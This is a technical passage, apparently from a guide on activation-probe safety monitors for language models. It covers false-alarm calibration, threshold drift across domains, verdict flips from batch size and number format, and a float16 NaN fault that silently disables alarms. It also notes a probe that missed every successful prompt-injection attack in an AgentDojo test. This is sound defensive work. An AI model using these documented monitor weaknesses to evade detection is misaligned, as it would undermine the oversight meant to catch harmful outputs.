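Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and only scores above the threshold count as alarms. With 1,000 harmless conversations and α = 1%, r is 5, so four conversations exceed the threshold instead of ten. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, but the monitor will miss more harmful cases. The rule requires at least 59 conversations to set a threshold for a 5% rate, or 299 for a 1% rate.

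The examples have to be whole conversations, or whatever unit triggers one review. False alarms build up over readings as they do over tokens. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten readings per conversation will trigger at least one in 40.1% of harmless conversations. Adding more readings from the same conversations doesn't help, because they aren't independent examples.

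Gao's rule also assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration data. In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that AI agents read, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for a combination of probe and text features. Chance alone would produce a rate as high as the probe's less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases probably differed.

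Another probe in the same test averaged activations over the prompt. It had an AUROC of 0.922 across single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded.

### When a threshold moves to a new subject

In the compliance audit, directions transferred better than thresholds. Sadhu and colleagues took the direction and threshold from each of their 20 areas of regulation and applied them to every other area. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas. But thresholds set for 5% false alarms gave a median false-alarm rate of 7% in the new area, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile.

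A uniform shift in scores could produce both results. If every text in a new area scores one standard deviation higher, AUROC stays the same but a 5% false-alarm rate rises to about 26%, assuming normally distributed scores. Some of the spread in the audit probably comes from small samples, since no area had more than about 100 compliant texts for setting the threshold. Even so, a developer should set the threshold on harmless texts from the service where the monitor will run.

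### Rounding and changed replies

Like a change of batch size, a different number format slightly changes a model's activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri trained 768 probes under one set-up and tested them under others. The set-ups combined batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts with three formats: float32, which is the most precise, and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. Khatri then compared verdicts from pairs of runs, text by text:

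| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that flipped | Flipped, same generated tokens | Flipped, different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most verdict flips during generation occurred because the model wrote different text. In bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had produced different tokens by token 20 in 25% of cases. In float32, the same change flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. To reproduce an alarm later, a developer should store the reply's token IDs and run them through the model again, because a newly generated reply may differ.

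Most of these flips don't show up in accuracy because they go in both directions. At token 20, accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, while 2.76% of verdicts flipped. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often verdicts agree on individual examples. The tasks were film-review sentiment and spam detection, and a safety probe with more borderline cases may be less stable.

Gemma-3-4B had a more serious problem in float16. Its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and every reading from the middle of the model onwards became NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, the test "NaN > threshold" is false, so a monitor would never raise an alarm. The code should treat a NaN score as a monitor failure, not as a harmless result.

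### Which changes reopen the comparison

A full site comparison after every update would be too expensive, and most updates don't need one:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New base model, property or deadline | Reopen the site comparison |
| New format that puts other text between the evidence and the probe's position, or much longer texts | Reopen the site comparison |
| Fine-tuning | Test the frozen probe; if it fails, retrain it at the same site and set a new threshold; reopen the comparison only if that also fails |
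| New subject area or group of users | Set a new threshold if AUROC holds there |
| New limit on false alarms, or more readings per conversation | Set a new threshold |
| Quantized weights | Test the frozen probe; change nothing if recall and false alarms hold |
| New batch size, or a switch between float32 and bfloat16, for a probe on the prompt | Neither, if the stored prompts give nearly the same scores |
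| New serving software | Neither, if token IDs match and activations agree closely |

The table is stricter for fine-tuning than for quantization because fine-tuning broke far more of the frozen probes that Duan tested. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on 256 examples to change the model's refusals lowered standard probes' performance by 8.1 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

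Retraining at the same site, which recovered most of the loss in Duan's study, can take very little data. When Sadhu and colleagues trained new last-token probes on fine-tuned versions of three models, using ten pairs of texts each time, AUROC stayed within 0.007 of its value on the original models. Before retraining, Duan suggests trying to realign the old and new activations, which requires no labels. The repaired probe then needs a new final test.

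Counting alarms in live use can reveal some faults that these rules miss. Staff will notice if a service that normally has 500 alarms a day starts having 1,000. A fall in recall is harder to see, because harmful requests may be so rare that missing them barely changes the total. The developer should therefore regularly send known harmful requests through the live system, including some that the model answers, and check that the monitor still catches them.
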